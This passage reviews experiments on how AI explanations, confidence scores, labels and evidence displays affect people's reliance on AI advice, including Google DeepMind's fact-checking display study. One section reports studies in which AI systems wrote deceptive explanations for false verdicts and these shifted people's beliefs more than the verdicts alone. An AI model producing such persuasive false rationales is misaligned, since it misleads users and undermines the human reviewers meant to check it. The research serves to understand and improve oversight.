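A third, exploratory experiment made the errors even easier to see by changing the colour of the route from the point where it crossed a wall. The 15 people who saw this version never accepted a wrong recommendation. The group was tiny, but the result suggests that people don't follow an AI when they can plainly see it is wrong.

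Vasconcelos and colleagues explain these results by treating reliance as a choice, though not always a conscious one. A person can accept the AI's recommendation without effort, solve the problem alone, which may take a lot of effort, or check the AI's answer, with the effort depending on the explanation. People weigh the effort against what a correct answer is worth to them. On this account, an explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes checking the answer much easier than solving the problem.

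The account also predicts that people will check more when more is at stake. In the fourth experiment, participants earned either 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct maze, and they accepted fewer wrong recommendations at the higher rate. Participants who accepted every recommendation would be right about four times in five, so perfect checking would add at most about 10 cents per maze on average at the higher rate and a fraction of a cent at the lower. If the AI were right 99% of the time, checking would add at most 1% of the reward. Reviewers therefore have less reason to check each answer from a more accurate AI, unless someone rewards them specifically for catching its errors.

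In the fifth experiment, people chose between more pay without an explanation and less pay with one. As the account predicts, they gave up more pay for the drawn route on medium mazes than on easy ones, and more for the drawn route than for the written directions.

These experiments don't show whether hiding the AI's output would have worked even better. Vasconcelos and colleagues measure over-reliance as the share of wrong recommendations that people accept, which is the looser definition, and none of their five experiments had a comparison group working without the AI. The experiments also used ideal explanations that made every error plainly visible, which real systems seldom offer. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Vasconcelos said that developers have few explanation techniques that take substantially less work to check than doing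 the task by hand, and that perhaps they need to build some.

### Explanations that let people verify the answer

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, make a related argument that puts less weight on effort. They hold that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the recommended answer, and that it matters much less whether the explanation faithfully describes how the AI reached that answer. For a single decision, a made-up justification that a person can check is more useful than an accurate account of the model's weights that nobody can follow.

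They compare two explanations that look the same on screen. An AI says that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence to that effect in a trusted encyclopaedia, which settles the question. Another AI says that a film review is positive and highlights its praise for the special effects. The praise is real, but the review ends by calling the film terrible, and the highlight gives no hint of it. (The Einstein quotation is closer to evidence than to a rationale, and a designer could show it without the verdict.)

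To test the idea, Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from published experiments by whether the explanation allowed verification:

| Could people verify the answer from the explanation? | Results | Complementary performance |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 | In all 5 |
| No | 21 | In none |
| No | 3 | Yes, but the AI's answer and confidence score achieved it without explanations |

The split is remarkably clean, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Fok and Weld classified experiments whose results were already public, and they describe verifiability as a matter of degree, so knowing a result could have influenced the label. They also tracked overall accuracy, and a team can be more accurate than either of its members while still missing many of the AI's errors.

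Some questions have one answer that is easier to verify than its opposite. A legal route to an exit proves that a maze has one, but a route through a wall doesn't prove that it has none. One route proves very little about which of three exits is nearest, and Fok and Weld predict that people would need to see the shortest route to each.

The claim about the Sydney Harbour Bridge is an example. One longer bridge is enough to prove the sentence inaccurate, so a rationale that names the Bayonne Bridge and gives its span is easy to verify. Proving the sentence accurate would require a comparison with every arch bridge in the world, because it says "longest". A fact-checking system could therefore give checkable reasons for rejecting such a sentence but only suggestive ones for accepting it. Its rationales would help least with wrong acceptances, which are the mistakes a reviewer most needs to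 catch here.

Some explanations merely repeat the recommendation in another form. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) reports a pilot study with 121 people in which advice on whether to grant a loan was explained by showing the profit or loss that the AI predicted for each choice. With these figures, people followed the AI more, especially when it was wrong. The figures came from the same model as the advice, so they supported the advice even when it was wrong.

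### How well these accounts explain Bansal's results

Both accounts can explain why explanations did not help in Bansal's experiment. People labelled a review in about 17 seconds, so highlights could save them little effort. LSAT questions were harder, but Vasconcelos and colleagues think the written arguments were too complicated to make checking easier. Fok and Weld classify both kinds of explanation as unverifiable. Highlights show which words influenced the model but not whether the whole review is favourable, and an argument for one LSAT answer does not rule out the other three.

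Neither account explains why people did worse on cases where the AI was wrong. If an explanation only fails to make checking easier, people should accept as many wrong answers as before. That happened with the written maze directions, but those were lists of turns and contained no argument. The LSAT explanations did contain arguments, some of them for wrong answers. An explanation's effect seems to depend on how easily a person can check it and how convincing it is to someone who doesn't. A hard-to-check explanation changes little unless it sounds reasonable, in which case it does harm.

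Neither account readily explains the results for book reviews. The highlights were of the same kind as those on the beer reviews and no easier to verify, yet people who saw them caught more of the AI's errors.

On any of these views, explanations are less likely to help with the income and pass-or-fail predictions that Marusich and colleagues used. Nobody can confirm from a student's study hours and absences that the student passed, so a reader can judge only whether the rationale sounds plausible.

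### Wrong and deceptive explanations

In most of these experiments, the explanation was an honest attempt to justify the AI's answer. Researchers have also tested false explanations and explanations that a model wrote to defend a false verdict.

In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 1,192 people rated statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), then saw an AI's verdict and revised their rating. Some people rated news headlines and others rated trivia. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Some participants saw only the verdict, while others also saw a reason for it. GPT-3 wrote the reasons, and the researchers kept the better ones. The paper's sample trivia item reverses truth and deception by treating as true the claim that an aircraft's black box is black, though flight recorders are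 orange, but the main findings concern the headlines.

A wrong AI verdict without an explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation increased these shifts by a further 0.32 and 0.72 points, making them over 40% larger. The verdict alone still accounted for about 70% of the total shift, so withholding only the explanation would have left most of the AI's influence in place.

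Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. This may be due more to the measure than to deception, since a person who already doubts a false headline can't lower their rating much when an honest AI confirms the doubt. Some deceptive explanations were logically invalid, meaning that the verdict would not follow even if the stated reasons were true, and people were less inclined to believe false headlines after reading these. A reader can notice such a gap without looking anything up, so this result fits the argument about verification. Scoring well on a test of reflective thinking gave no detectable protection, and people who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a false headline were somewhat more likely to believe the deceptive explanation.

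An AI can also give a false reason for a correct answer. *Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on this with 160 people who classified buildings by architectural style. Participants received no help, correct advice alone, correct advice with a correct explanation, or correct advice with an incorrect explanation. Those who saw incorrect explanations performed worse while working with the AI. They also did worse when they later classified buildings on their own, and they gave flawed reasons for their choices.

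A reviewer who has learned a false rule from the AI's earlier rationales will apply it to the next case even when the AI's output is hidden. Spitzer and colleagues also cite a study of medical diagnosis by Vicente and Matute (2023), in which people who had worked with a faulty AI adopted its pattern of errors. In such cases, a comparison with "unaided" reviewers would understate the AI's influence, because an error it had induced earlier would look like one that the reviewer and the AI made independently.

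Explanations can also make people reject an AI's advice for reasons mostly unrelated to whether it is right. Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment by Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl in which an AI read short biographies and predicted whether each person was a teacher or a professor. The explanations highlighted either words relevant to the job, such as "research" and "schools", or gendered words, such as "he" and "she". Participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI when it highlighted gendered words, because they suspected bias. Those overrides were no more accurate than the others.

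The participants were reasonably suspicious of the AI's method, but a poor method can still produce a correct prediction. Fok and Weld call this being right for the wrong reason, and point out that even someone who doesn't assume the prediction is wrong must then solve the case from scratch. In signal detection terms, the highlighted words shifted people's criterion without improving their sensitivity.

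### The pooled effect

The newest meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), pooled 33 studies of classification tasks supported by explainable AI (XAI) and found that explanations add very little accuracy on average. The explanations showed which features influenced the model's answer, what change would have altered it, or similar examples. The table gives effects as standardised mean differences, which divide the gap between two groups' average scores by the spread of individual scores.

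| Comparison | Effect on accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations against no AI | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI with explanations against AI alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, without studies at high risk of bias | 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.15 |

The first row mostly reflects the usefulness of the AI's advice, because it combines the recommendation with the explanation. The second row, based on 7,706 participants, isolates what the explanation adds. An effect of 0.09 would be about half a percentage point on Bansal's beer reviews, where individual scores had a standard deviation of 5 points. In the studies that Haag rated at low risk of bias, the effect was 0.05 and not statistically significant, while in the few at high risk it was 0.28. None of the three types of explanation worked reliably better than the others.

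An average this close to zero could mean that people ignore explanations, or that explanations help when the AI is right and do equal harm when it is wrong. Haag's measure, the share of all decisions that were correct, cannot distinguish between these possibilities. Most of the rationales in the pool are unlike the fluent paragraphs that language models now produce. The experiment by Marusich and colleagues is much smaller, but it is a better guide to the effects of such paragraphs.

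Some studies find that explanations help both when the AI is right and when it is wrong. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension of radiology*, explanations reduced people's errors in judging radiology reports in both cases. The researchers think the explanations prompted people to monitor their own reasoning, and that this may sometimes have led a person to the correct answer when both the person and the AI had started out wrong. This benefit, which the simple model of advice-taking rules out, is the strongest reason not to treat Bansal's result as a law.

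### From crowd workers to trained reviewers

Nearly all of these experiments used crowd workers, which let researchers randomly assign hundreds of people to different displays and score them on questions with known answers. Such studies can show that a rationale can make people accept wrong advice, and that the effect depends on the task and the explanation. They are a poor guide to the size of the effect in a hospital or a safety team.

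Professional reviewers may check an AI more or less carefully than participants in these experiments, partly because their incentives differ. If a 50-cent bonus makes people more careful with a maze, a professional who is answerable for a missed tumour may be more careful still, although a heavy caseload leaves less time for checking. Errors may also be rarer at work. The AI in Bansal's experiments was wrong on about one review in six and one LSAT question in three, and participants learned after every answer whether they had been right. Someone who reviews an AI that fails once in a hundred cases, and who rarely finds out about the failures, has much less reason to stay alert.

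Expertise could make explanations more useful or less. Fok and Weld note that people can verify an answer only if they know what a correct one looks like. A heatmap that marks a spot outside the lung would warn a radiologist that a cancer diagnosis is unsound, but might mean nothing to a crowd worker. However, an expert who can read the scan quickly saves little effort by studying the heatmap, just as people gained nothing from a route drawn on an easy maze.

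Results from studies of clinicians are as mixed as those from studies of crowd workers. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of the medical literature, found 13 studies that tested whether explanations change performance. Five reported an improvement, six no effect, and two a decline. This count does not account for the size of each study and, like the pooled average, does not separate cases where the AI was right from cases where it was wrong.

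The timing of an explanation may matter for experts as well. In two experiments described in *Knowing (Not) to Know*, domain experts made predictions and could delegate any of them to an AI. Those who first received an explanation of how the AI generally reached its predictions judged their own ability more accurately, delegated more often, and got better results from delegating. A general explanation contains no argument for a wrong answer on a particular case, so a designer could give it to reviewers in advance and still withhold the rationale for each case. However, the experiments measured how well experts delegated, not how many of the AI's errors they caught.

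## Laboratory experiments on confidence scores and predicted labels

A confidence score lacks the persuasive prose that makes some rationales harmful. A calibrated score also shows the reviewer which answers to doubt, which few rationales do. Suppose an AI labels 1,000 sentences, scoring 900 at 95% and 100 at 60%. If the scores are calibrated, about 45 of the high-scoring labels and 40 of the low-scoring ones are wrong. A reviewer with time to check only 100 sentences would come across 8 or 9 errors in a random sample, but about 40 in the low-scoring group.

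Showing scores could make the reviewer miss more of the 45 errors with high scores. Suppose the reviewer has time to look at everything and would catch 60% of the errors without scores, or 51 of the 85. If seeing the scores raises that rate to 90% on low-scoring sentences but lowers it to 30% on high-scoring ones, the reviewer catches only 49 or 50. Scores can help reviewers find low-scoring errors and still reduce the total they catch, so we need to know how reviewers respond to high scores as well as low ones.

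### When doubting the AI does not help

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested whether people use calibrated scores sensibly. They asked 72 crowd workers to predict whether people in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000. For each person, the workers saw eight attributes, such as age and occupation, and how many in ten people with each attribute earned more than that amount. They gave their own answer and then chose between it and the AI's. Half also saw a confidence score, worded as the number of times in ten that the model was right about similar people. The researchers drew equal numbers of cases from five confidence bands between 50% and 100%, so uncertain cases were common.

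Workers who didn't see confidence scores took the AI's answer about equally often whatever its confidence. Those who saw scores took it much more often when the AI's confidence was above 80% and, if anything, less often when it was below 60%. This is good trust calibration, meaning that people rely on the AI more when it is more likely to be right. But the final answers of workers who saw scores were no more accurate than those of workers who didn't.

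Zhang and colleagues suggest that the workers and the AI tended to err on the same cases. The workers alone were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%. When a person and the AI disagree on a question with two possible answers, one of them must be right, so overriding the AI throughout a confidence band improves accuracy only if the person is right more often than the AI in that band. The AI was more accurate in every band, although by less when its confidence was low.

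The overlap in errors removed the benefit. If the workers' errors had been independent of the AI's, the workers would have been right about 65% of the time in every band, including the lowest, where a calibrated AI is right only about 55% of the time. Doubting the AI in that band would then have raised accuracy by ten percentage points there, but by only two points over all five bands. An experiment with 36 people in each group could easily miss a gain of that size.

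The researchers also trained a second model without marital status, the most informative attribute, and told some workers that they had information the AI lacked. This did not significantly change how often those workers relied on the AI. But the second model was nearly as accurate as the first (83% against 84%), so the extra information gave them little advantage. A follow-up with nine people replaced the confidence score with a chart of how each attribute contributed to the prediction. The chart improved neither trust calibration nor accuracy, but nine people are too few for the result to be conclusive.

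### Pilots with evidence of their own

Pilots can observe how an aircraft responds to their actions, which gives them evidence that a decision aid may not have had when it gave its advice. *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) reports an experiment in which 30 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. A neural network helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the system's overall reliability, while the other half saw continually updated information about its confidence.

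The pilots who saw updated confidence scores had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing. They were more likely to reverse their first response when it was not working, and they estimated the system's accuracy more precisely. These results fit Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that scores improve decisions when people can contribute knowledge of their own. A pilot who sees a low score and feels the aircraft handling worse has two reasons to try the opposite response. But the experiment did not vary what the pilots knew, so this is only a plausible explanation.

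An overall reliability figure does not tell people which answers to doubt, and they may rely on how sure they feel. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, researchers told participants the AI had been right about 76% of the time, yet people who saw its answers answered only about half of the questions correctly. Each extra point of confidence in their own initial answer lowered the odds of switching to a conflicting AI answer by about 42%.

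### Four displays for skin lesions

The form of a score can matter as much as its accuracy. In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, 2020), 302 raters, most of them dermatologists or trainees, diagnosed images of skin lesions, first alone and then with one of four kinds of help. They had to choose among seven diagnoses, some cancerous and some benign. The displays produced very different results:

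| Display | Average time per answer | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's probability for each diagnosis | 4.6 seconds | Rose from 63.6% to 77.0% |
| Share of earlier human raters who chose each diagnosis | 4.5 seconds | Rose |
| The AI's probability that the lesion was malignant | 5.2 seconds | No improvement |
| Similar images with known diagnoses | 16.5 seconds | No improvement |

The probability of malignancy could not help much with a choice among seven diagnoses. The similar images came closest to providing evidence without a predicted diagnosis, and raters had to work out the diagnosis from the resemblances themselves. This took more than three times as long as reading the probabilities, and raters gradually stopped enlarging the images. Withholding the predicted diagnosis did not make reviewers more careful here, though a better display of similar images might have.

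The 13-point gain is one of the best results for any confidence display, but part of it must come from the AI's recommendation, because the probabilities also show which diagnosis the AI rates most likely. The test gave equal weight to all seven diagnoses. With the same weighting, the network alone was right on about 77.7% of the benchmark images, slightly more than the raters achieved with its help.

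Raters used the probabilities to judge how far to trust the network over themselves. They switched more often when the network's top diagnosis had a much higher probability than their own. When they kept a diagnosis that differed from the network's top choice, it was usually the one ranked second or third. Raters also changed 14.7% of the diagnoses they had made quickly, compared with 37.5% of those they had made slowly. The researchers took speed as a sign of confidence. Experts benefited from the display only in cases where they had been unsure.

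Tschandl and colleagues then tested the effect of wrong scores in a further experiment with 155 raters. They took images that the network had diagnosed correctly and rearranged its probabilities so that a random wrong diagnosis ranked highest. The true probabilities had raised the raters' accuracy by a median of 9.5 points, but the altered ones lowered it to a median of 6.3 points below what the same people achieved alone. Raters at every level of experience were vulnerable. This is over-reliance in the strict sense, because the comparison is with the raters' own unaided diagnoses.

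The size of that loss may differ for ordinary AI errors. A calibrated network's top probability is more likely to be low when it makes a mistake, which would warn the rater. But a real mistake is also likely to resemble the correct diagnosis, which makes it harder to reject than a random choice. The experiment better represents a network that is confidently wrong, as can happen with images unlike those in its training data. The study's network was 53.9% accurate on photographs that patients had taken themselves, compared with 76.2% on the benchmark images.

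### Scores that carry no information

Researchers can isolate anchoring by assigning scores at random. A random score contains no information about the case, so any influence it has on people's judgments is undue. Stewart and Kukucka (2025) used this method with 149 members of the public in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*. Each participant compared a surveillance image of a robber with three faces that a recognition program had supposedly found. The faces were randomly assigned "biometric confidence scores" of 98, 90 and 84. Participants rated each face's similarity to the robber on a scale from 1 to 7, then identified one as the robber or rejected all three.

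| Score shown with the face | Average similarity rating | Share of identifications |
|---|---|---|
| 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |

The similarity ratings followed the scores, so the scores changed how similar the faces looked, or at least how similar people said they looked. They did not change whom people accused. Among the 110 people who picked someone, each face was about equally likely to be chosen whatever its score. All the faces presumably belonged to innocent people, so every identification was an error. But everyone saw scores, so we cannot tell whether seeing them made people more willing to accuse someone.

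Biographical details had nearly the opposite effect. In a second task, Stewart and Kukucka described one of three faces, chosen at random, as belonging to a man with previous convictions for similar crimes. That face drew 51.2% of the identifications, but the details had only a marginal overall effect on similarity ratings. Stewart and Kukucka say the contrast between the tasks could be due to the type of information, a story rather than a number, or to the race of the faces, which were all white in the first task and all Black in the second. Most participants were white, and people find it harder to match faces of another race.

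They also give reasons to think biases would be stronger in real searches, which return longer lists and closer lookalikes. In addition, they had planned to exclude inattentive participants, but kept everyone when only 21 people passed the check. On the other hand, their participants were untrained, and professional examiners tend to be more cautious about declaring a match. The effect on ratings may also be exaggerated, because the faces scored 98, 90 and 84 always came first, second and third. Some of the effect could therefore be due to list order, which is known to sway fingerprint examiners.

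### Labels that move the criterion

A predicted label without a score gives people no indication of when to doubt it. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested such labels on 376 volunteers and excluded 33 who misjudged pairs of celebrity photographs. The rest rated 12 pairs of faces on a seven-step scale from certainly different people to certainly the same person. One group saw only the faces. The others also saw the label "same person" or "different people", which they believed came from a computer or from another human. The researchers labelled each pair "same person" for some volunteers and "different people" for others, so the labels were right half the time.

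Regrouping the published rates by whether the label was correct shows what the labels did:

| Share of pairs judged correctly | No label | Correct label | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of the same person | 70% | 72% | 66% |
| Photographs of different people | 81% | 83% | 75% |

Compared with the unlabelled group, correct labels raised accuracy by about 2 points and wrong labels lowered it by about 5. This comparison is rough because the unlabelled group consisted of different people, but the difference between correct and wrong labels was statistically clear. Overall accuracy was nearly the same in every condition.

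Howard and colleagues used signal detection theory to work out why. The volunteers' sensitivity (how well they told matching pairs from non-matching ones) did not change detectably. It should have fallen if the labels had distracted them from the faces, as earlier researchers had proposed. Their criterion, or how much similarity they required before calling a pair a match, did change. It was 0.05 when the label was "same person" and 0.27 when it was "different people". In the middle of the scale, this shift amounted to one full step, for example from "not sure" to "somewhat certain" that the two were the same person. The average rating moved by 0.39 of a step.

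Labels from a human and labels from a computer moved volunteers' judgments by almost the same amount, even though more volunteers said they distrusted other people's ability to identify faces (18%) than computers' (8%). Telling reviewers to be sceptical of a source may therefore do little if they can still see its answer.

Moving towards a label is a mistake only when the label is uninformative. If the label were right 95% of the time and people responded as they did in this experiment, their overall accuracy would rise by one to two points, but they would still be five points worse at catching the label's errors. People who knew the label was this accurate would probably follow it more closely, which would make both effects larger.

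Errors in randomly assigned labels are also distributed differently across cases than a real system's errors. *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which people were less accurate on face pairs that were also difficult for an algorithm, a sign that people and algorithms tend to make errors on the same pairs.

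Mueller and colleagues used the real output of a research system and made mismatches rare, as they are at a border. Only 16 of their 160 pairs showed two different people. Participants judged each pair with and without the system's input, which was either its similarity score or only its decision. They were equally accurate with either, but when they had only the decision, they leaned towards calling pairs a match and were overconfident on the difficult ones. With the score, people can at least see when a call was close to the threshold.

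That tendency to see a match is dangerous in passport checks, which are meant to catch rare impostors. Mueller and colleagues cite an experiment in which people missed a quarter of the mismatched pairs when half of all pairs were mismatched, and nearly half when only a tenth were. In their own experiment, the system was right on every pair, so they could not test whether a score helps people catch a system's mistakes. Participants did under-rely on the system, since none matched its perfect record.

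### Confidence that a language model states

The scores in most of these experiments came from classifiers, which assign a probability to each possible answer. A language model can also state its confidence in its written answer, as a phrase or a percentage, which researchers call verbal confidence. Verbal confidence is easy to obtain, but it is also generated text and may not match how often the model is right. The fact-checking system that Jain and colleagues tested avoided this problem by counting how many of its 50 runs agreed.

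Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, observed how people used the confidence scores that AI agents reported during a trivia tournament. The 23 players were experienced competitors, and outside participants had built the 16 agents from language models such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. On some questions, a team first agreed on its own answer, then saw answers from two agents, each with a confidence score and a short explanation, and then chose a final answer. With the agents' help, the teams' accuracy on these questions rose from 42.8% to 81.7%.

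The agents' confidence scores were a poor way to choose between their answers. For example, when asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, one agent said carbon with 93% confidence, and another correctly said nitrogen with 87%. Gor and colleagues report that teams who chose between conflicting answers by confidence were right 52.3% of the time, or 54.5% in a breakdown in the appendix. The appendix figure is based on about 11 decisions, far too few to tell a useless score from a fairly good one. Teams who relied on their own knowledge of the subject were right about nine times in ten, but they may have been able to do so mainly on easier questions.

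The builders had used different methods to produce the scores, so 93% from one agent did not mean the same as 93% from another. Gor and colleagues conclude that the scores were usable within a single agent but not for comparing agents, and recommend putting them on a common scale. Players sometimes found the explanations more useful than the scores. One team abandoned its own answer, which one agent had endorsed at 95%, for the correct answer, which another had given at 80%, because the second agent had cited the text of the question.

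Agreement from an AI had a stronger effect than any confidence score. When a team was confident in a wrong answer and one agent repeated it while the other gave the right one, the team kept its wrong answer in 17 of 21 cases (81%). When neither agent repeated the team's answer and a correct answer was available, confident teams failed to adopt it only 8.3% of the time. The team and the agent had made the same mistake, but the agent's agreement made it harder to correct. This looks like the double counting that theorists describe.

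These findings are observational, so an agent with high confidence may also have been answering easier questions or writing better explanations. The questions deliberately targeted known weaknesses of humans and AI, and the agents ran on models that are now well behind the best. Newer models may state their confidence more accurately. The teams improved with practice, and when the two agents disagreed, how often teams picked the right one rose from 27.1% to 75.0% over the tournament.

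### When a score informs and when it only anchors

A score must be calibrated to inform a reviewer, but calibration is not enough. An AI that is right on 90% of sentences and gives every sentence a score of 90% is perfectly calibrated, but a reviewer cannot use its scores to decide which sentences to check. Scores must also distinguish right answers from wrong ones on the cases that reach the reviewer, which may be harder or more unusual than those the developers tested.

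A reviewer who doubts an answer because of a low score needs a way to find a better one. The census workers had only the same eight facts as the AI, so when the score was low they could only guess. But someone who sees a low score on the sentence about the Sydney Harbour Bridge can search for other arch bridges. This suggests that scores should be most useful to reviewers who can collect new evidence, consult a colleague or pass the case on, and least useful to those who must answer immediately from what is on the screen.

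Showing a verdict beside the score increases the risk of anchoring. *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* describes another simulator experiment on icing, in which some of the 27 pilots had a display that reported the icing condition and others had one that told them what to do. Both displays helped when their information was accurate, but pilots given inaccurate information did worse than those with no display, especially when the display gave commands. A display that reports the condition leaves pilots to choose the response, which gives them another chance to notice that something is wrong.

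People can also set a sensible threshold when they see only a probability. When the skin-lesion raters saw only the chance of malignancy, those who switched a diagnosis between benign and malignant did so around a cutoff below 25%, well under the 50% at which malignancy becomes the more likely answer. A low cutoff suits this task because missing a cancer is worse than a false alarm. A label based on a 50% threshold would have marked lesions between the raters' cutoff and 50% as benign.

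Some confidence scores reveal the AI's prediction. A reviewer who sees "30% likely to be accurate" can infer that the AI has classified the sentence as false, whereas "70% confident" does not reveal which answer the AI favours. Zhang and colleagues included the second kind of display in their experiment, showing workers the AI's confidence but not its prediction and asking whether they wanted to delegate the case to it. Even without seeing the prediction, workers delegated more of the high-confidence cases, just as workers who could see it adopted it more often when its score was high. But the workers who saw only the score had already given their own answers and could only keep them or delegate, so the experiment does not show whether a score alone would lead reviewers to examine the doubtful cases more carefully.

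## Experiments that show raters only part of the AI's output

Designers who worry that an AI's verdict will influence raters can hide it and still show the material the AI gathered. In the most detailed test, people who saw only an AI's sources checked facts more accurately when the AI was right and no less accurately when it was wrong. When people also saw its rationale and recommendation, their accuracy rose more when the AI was right but fell sharply when it was wrong. In later results from the same team, the sources stopped helping once the raters had more practice.

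### Ten displays of one fact-checker

Jain and colleagues ran the test at Google DeepMind with the fact-checking system described earlier. They used 1,918 sentences that Google's chatbot Gemini had written in reply to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence, and their majority label counted as the truth. The AI rater, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained on step-by-step fact-checks written by people, agreed with that label on 87.7% of the sentences. Paid online raters working without AI help agreed with it on 75.1%.

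The AI was much less accurate on 280 sentences where its confidence score was 62% or lower, meaning that its runs had split fairly evenly. It got 60.5% of these right, about 11 percentage points below the majority vote of the unassisted raters. A sensible workflow would send such sentences to people, so Jain and colleagues asked what those people should see.

They divided raters into ten groups, averaging 72 people, and gave each group a different display. Raters in every group could do their own research online. One group saw no AI output. Another saw the AI's search queries and results, and a third saw these plus the evidence, which was the quotations the AI had selected. Six groups saw different combinations of rationale, recommendation and confidence score, ranging from the recommendation alone to the full output. The last group saw two outputs side by side, one arguing that the sentence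 was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate.

The three displays below show the main pattern on the 280 low-confidence sentences:

| What raters saw | Accuracy, AI-right cases | Accuracy, AI-wrong cases | Accuracy, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI output | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Everything except the confidence score | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

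(The 45% is implied by the other two figures in its row and the AI's accuracy.)

Showing evidence raised accuracy by 8 points when the AI was right (p = .009), and the small rise when it was wrong was not statistically significant. The fuller display led to over-reliance in the strict sense, raising accuracy by about 15 points when the AI was right and lowering it by about 16 when it was wrong. Adding the confidence score to that display gave similar results, with 84% accuracy when the AI was right and another significant loss when it was wrong.

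The evidence display was the only one that significantly improved accuracy over all 280 sentences (p = .023). This support is modest because nine displays were compared with the same baseline, and the evidence display's overall lead over the fuller displays was not significant. The AI was wrong on only about 111 sentences, so a loss of a few points on those cases could have gone undetected. The main reason to prefer evidence over the full output is that the full output caused a large, clear loss in accuracy when the AI was wrong.

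Search results without selected quotations made no detectable difference, although raters spent longer on them than on any other display. The AI may have helped mainly by picking out the relevant lines, but the difference between search results with and without quotations was not significant either.

### What the confidence score added

Showing only the AI's recommendation and confidence score significantly lowered accuracy when the AI was wrong (p = .042), while showing the recommendation alone did not. This difference doesn't establish that the score caused the harm, because effects of almost the same size can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold. In Jain and colleagues' statistical model, the recommendation and score together lowered accuracy by about 9 points. The largest loss among the displays that missed significance was also about 9 points.

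The results from the fuller displays do not support the idea that scores caused the harm. When raters saw the score as well as the rationale and recommendation, the estimated loss when the AI was wrong was slightly smaller. But all the scores on these 280 sentences were low, indicating that the AI was unsure, so the experiment could not show whether a high score makes raters careless when the AI is confident but wrong.

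Jain and colleagues also offered raters in separate groups a bonus equal to their hourly pay for getting at least 80% of their answers right. Without AI help, the bonus raised accuracy on AI-wrong cases from about 61% to 67%. But raters who saw the rationale and recommendation still did much worse on these cases than unassisted raters with the same bonus. In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, higher pay made people accept fewer wrong recommendations. Anyone who traces a wrong route through a maze can see that it is wrong, but even someone who is trying hard may not notice a flawed argument about a fact.

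### Showing both sides

Seeing two opposing outputs did not help raters when the AI was right or hurt them when it was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 64.9%, slightly but not significantly below that of people working alone. This format resembles debate, a proposal from AI safety research in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person judges between them.

The result is a poor test of debate in general because Jain and colleagues had not trained the AI to argue for an assigned side. Raters also had twice as much text to read as in the next longest display, so many may have ignored it. Bansal and colleagues' adaptive explanations, which also argued for two answers when the AI was unsure, had not raised accuracy either.

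### Why a higher error correlation can be harmless

These figures also show how each display changed the correlation between the raters' errors and the AI's. If eW is the rater's error rate on AI-wrong cases and eR the rate on AI-right cases, the formula for joint errors can be rearranged to give

r = (eW − eR)·√(a(1−a)/(h(1−h)))

where a is again the AI's overall error rate and h the rater's. On the low-confidence sentences a is 0.395. Unassisted raters erred on 38.5% of AI-wrong cases and 28.7% of AI-right ones, which makes h about 0.326 and r about 0.10. With evidence, the two error rates were 36.0% and 20.7%, so h was about 0.267 and r about 0.17.

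| What raters saw | Error correlation, r | Rater and AI both wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI output | 0.10 | 15.2% of cases |
| Search results and evidence | 0.17 | 14.2% |
| Everything except the confidence score | 0.44 | about 22% |

Seeing evidence did not make raters miss more of the AI's errors, although it made their own errors more correlated with the AI's, which on its own would suggest a less independent check. The correlation rose because they made fewer mistakes on the cases the AI got right, so a larger share of their remaining mistakes were on the cases it got wrong.

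A reviewer who never rejected a correct answer but missed 36% of the AI's errors would clearly be better than the unassisted raters, yet this reviewer's errors would have a correlation of 0.50 with the AI's. A designer could also reduce the correlation by making reviewers worse on cases the AI got right.

Accuracy on AI-wrong cases is therefore a better target than low correlation. It should be reported with accuracy on AI-right cases, because a reviewer who rejected every AI answer to a true-or-false question would catch every error but be useless. Raters did well on both measures with the evidence display, whereas the fuller display improved their accuracy on AI-right cases but made them miss AI errors they would otherwise have caught.

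### Routing by confidence

A system can also use confidence scores to choose which cases people review without showing them the scores. Jain and colleagues calculated how accurate the final labels would be if the AI labeled every sentence with a confidence score above 62% and a majority vote of several raters labeled the rest. With votes from unassisted raters, accuracy over all 1,918 sentences rose from the AI's 87.7% to 89.3%. With votes from raters who had seen evidence, it rose to 91.3%. Both improvements were statistically significant and count as complementary performance.

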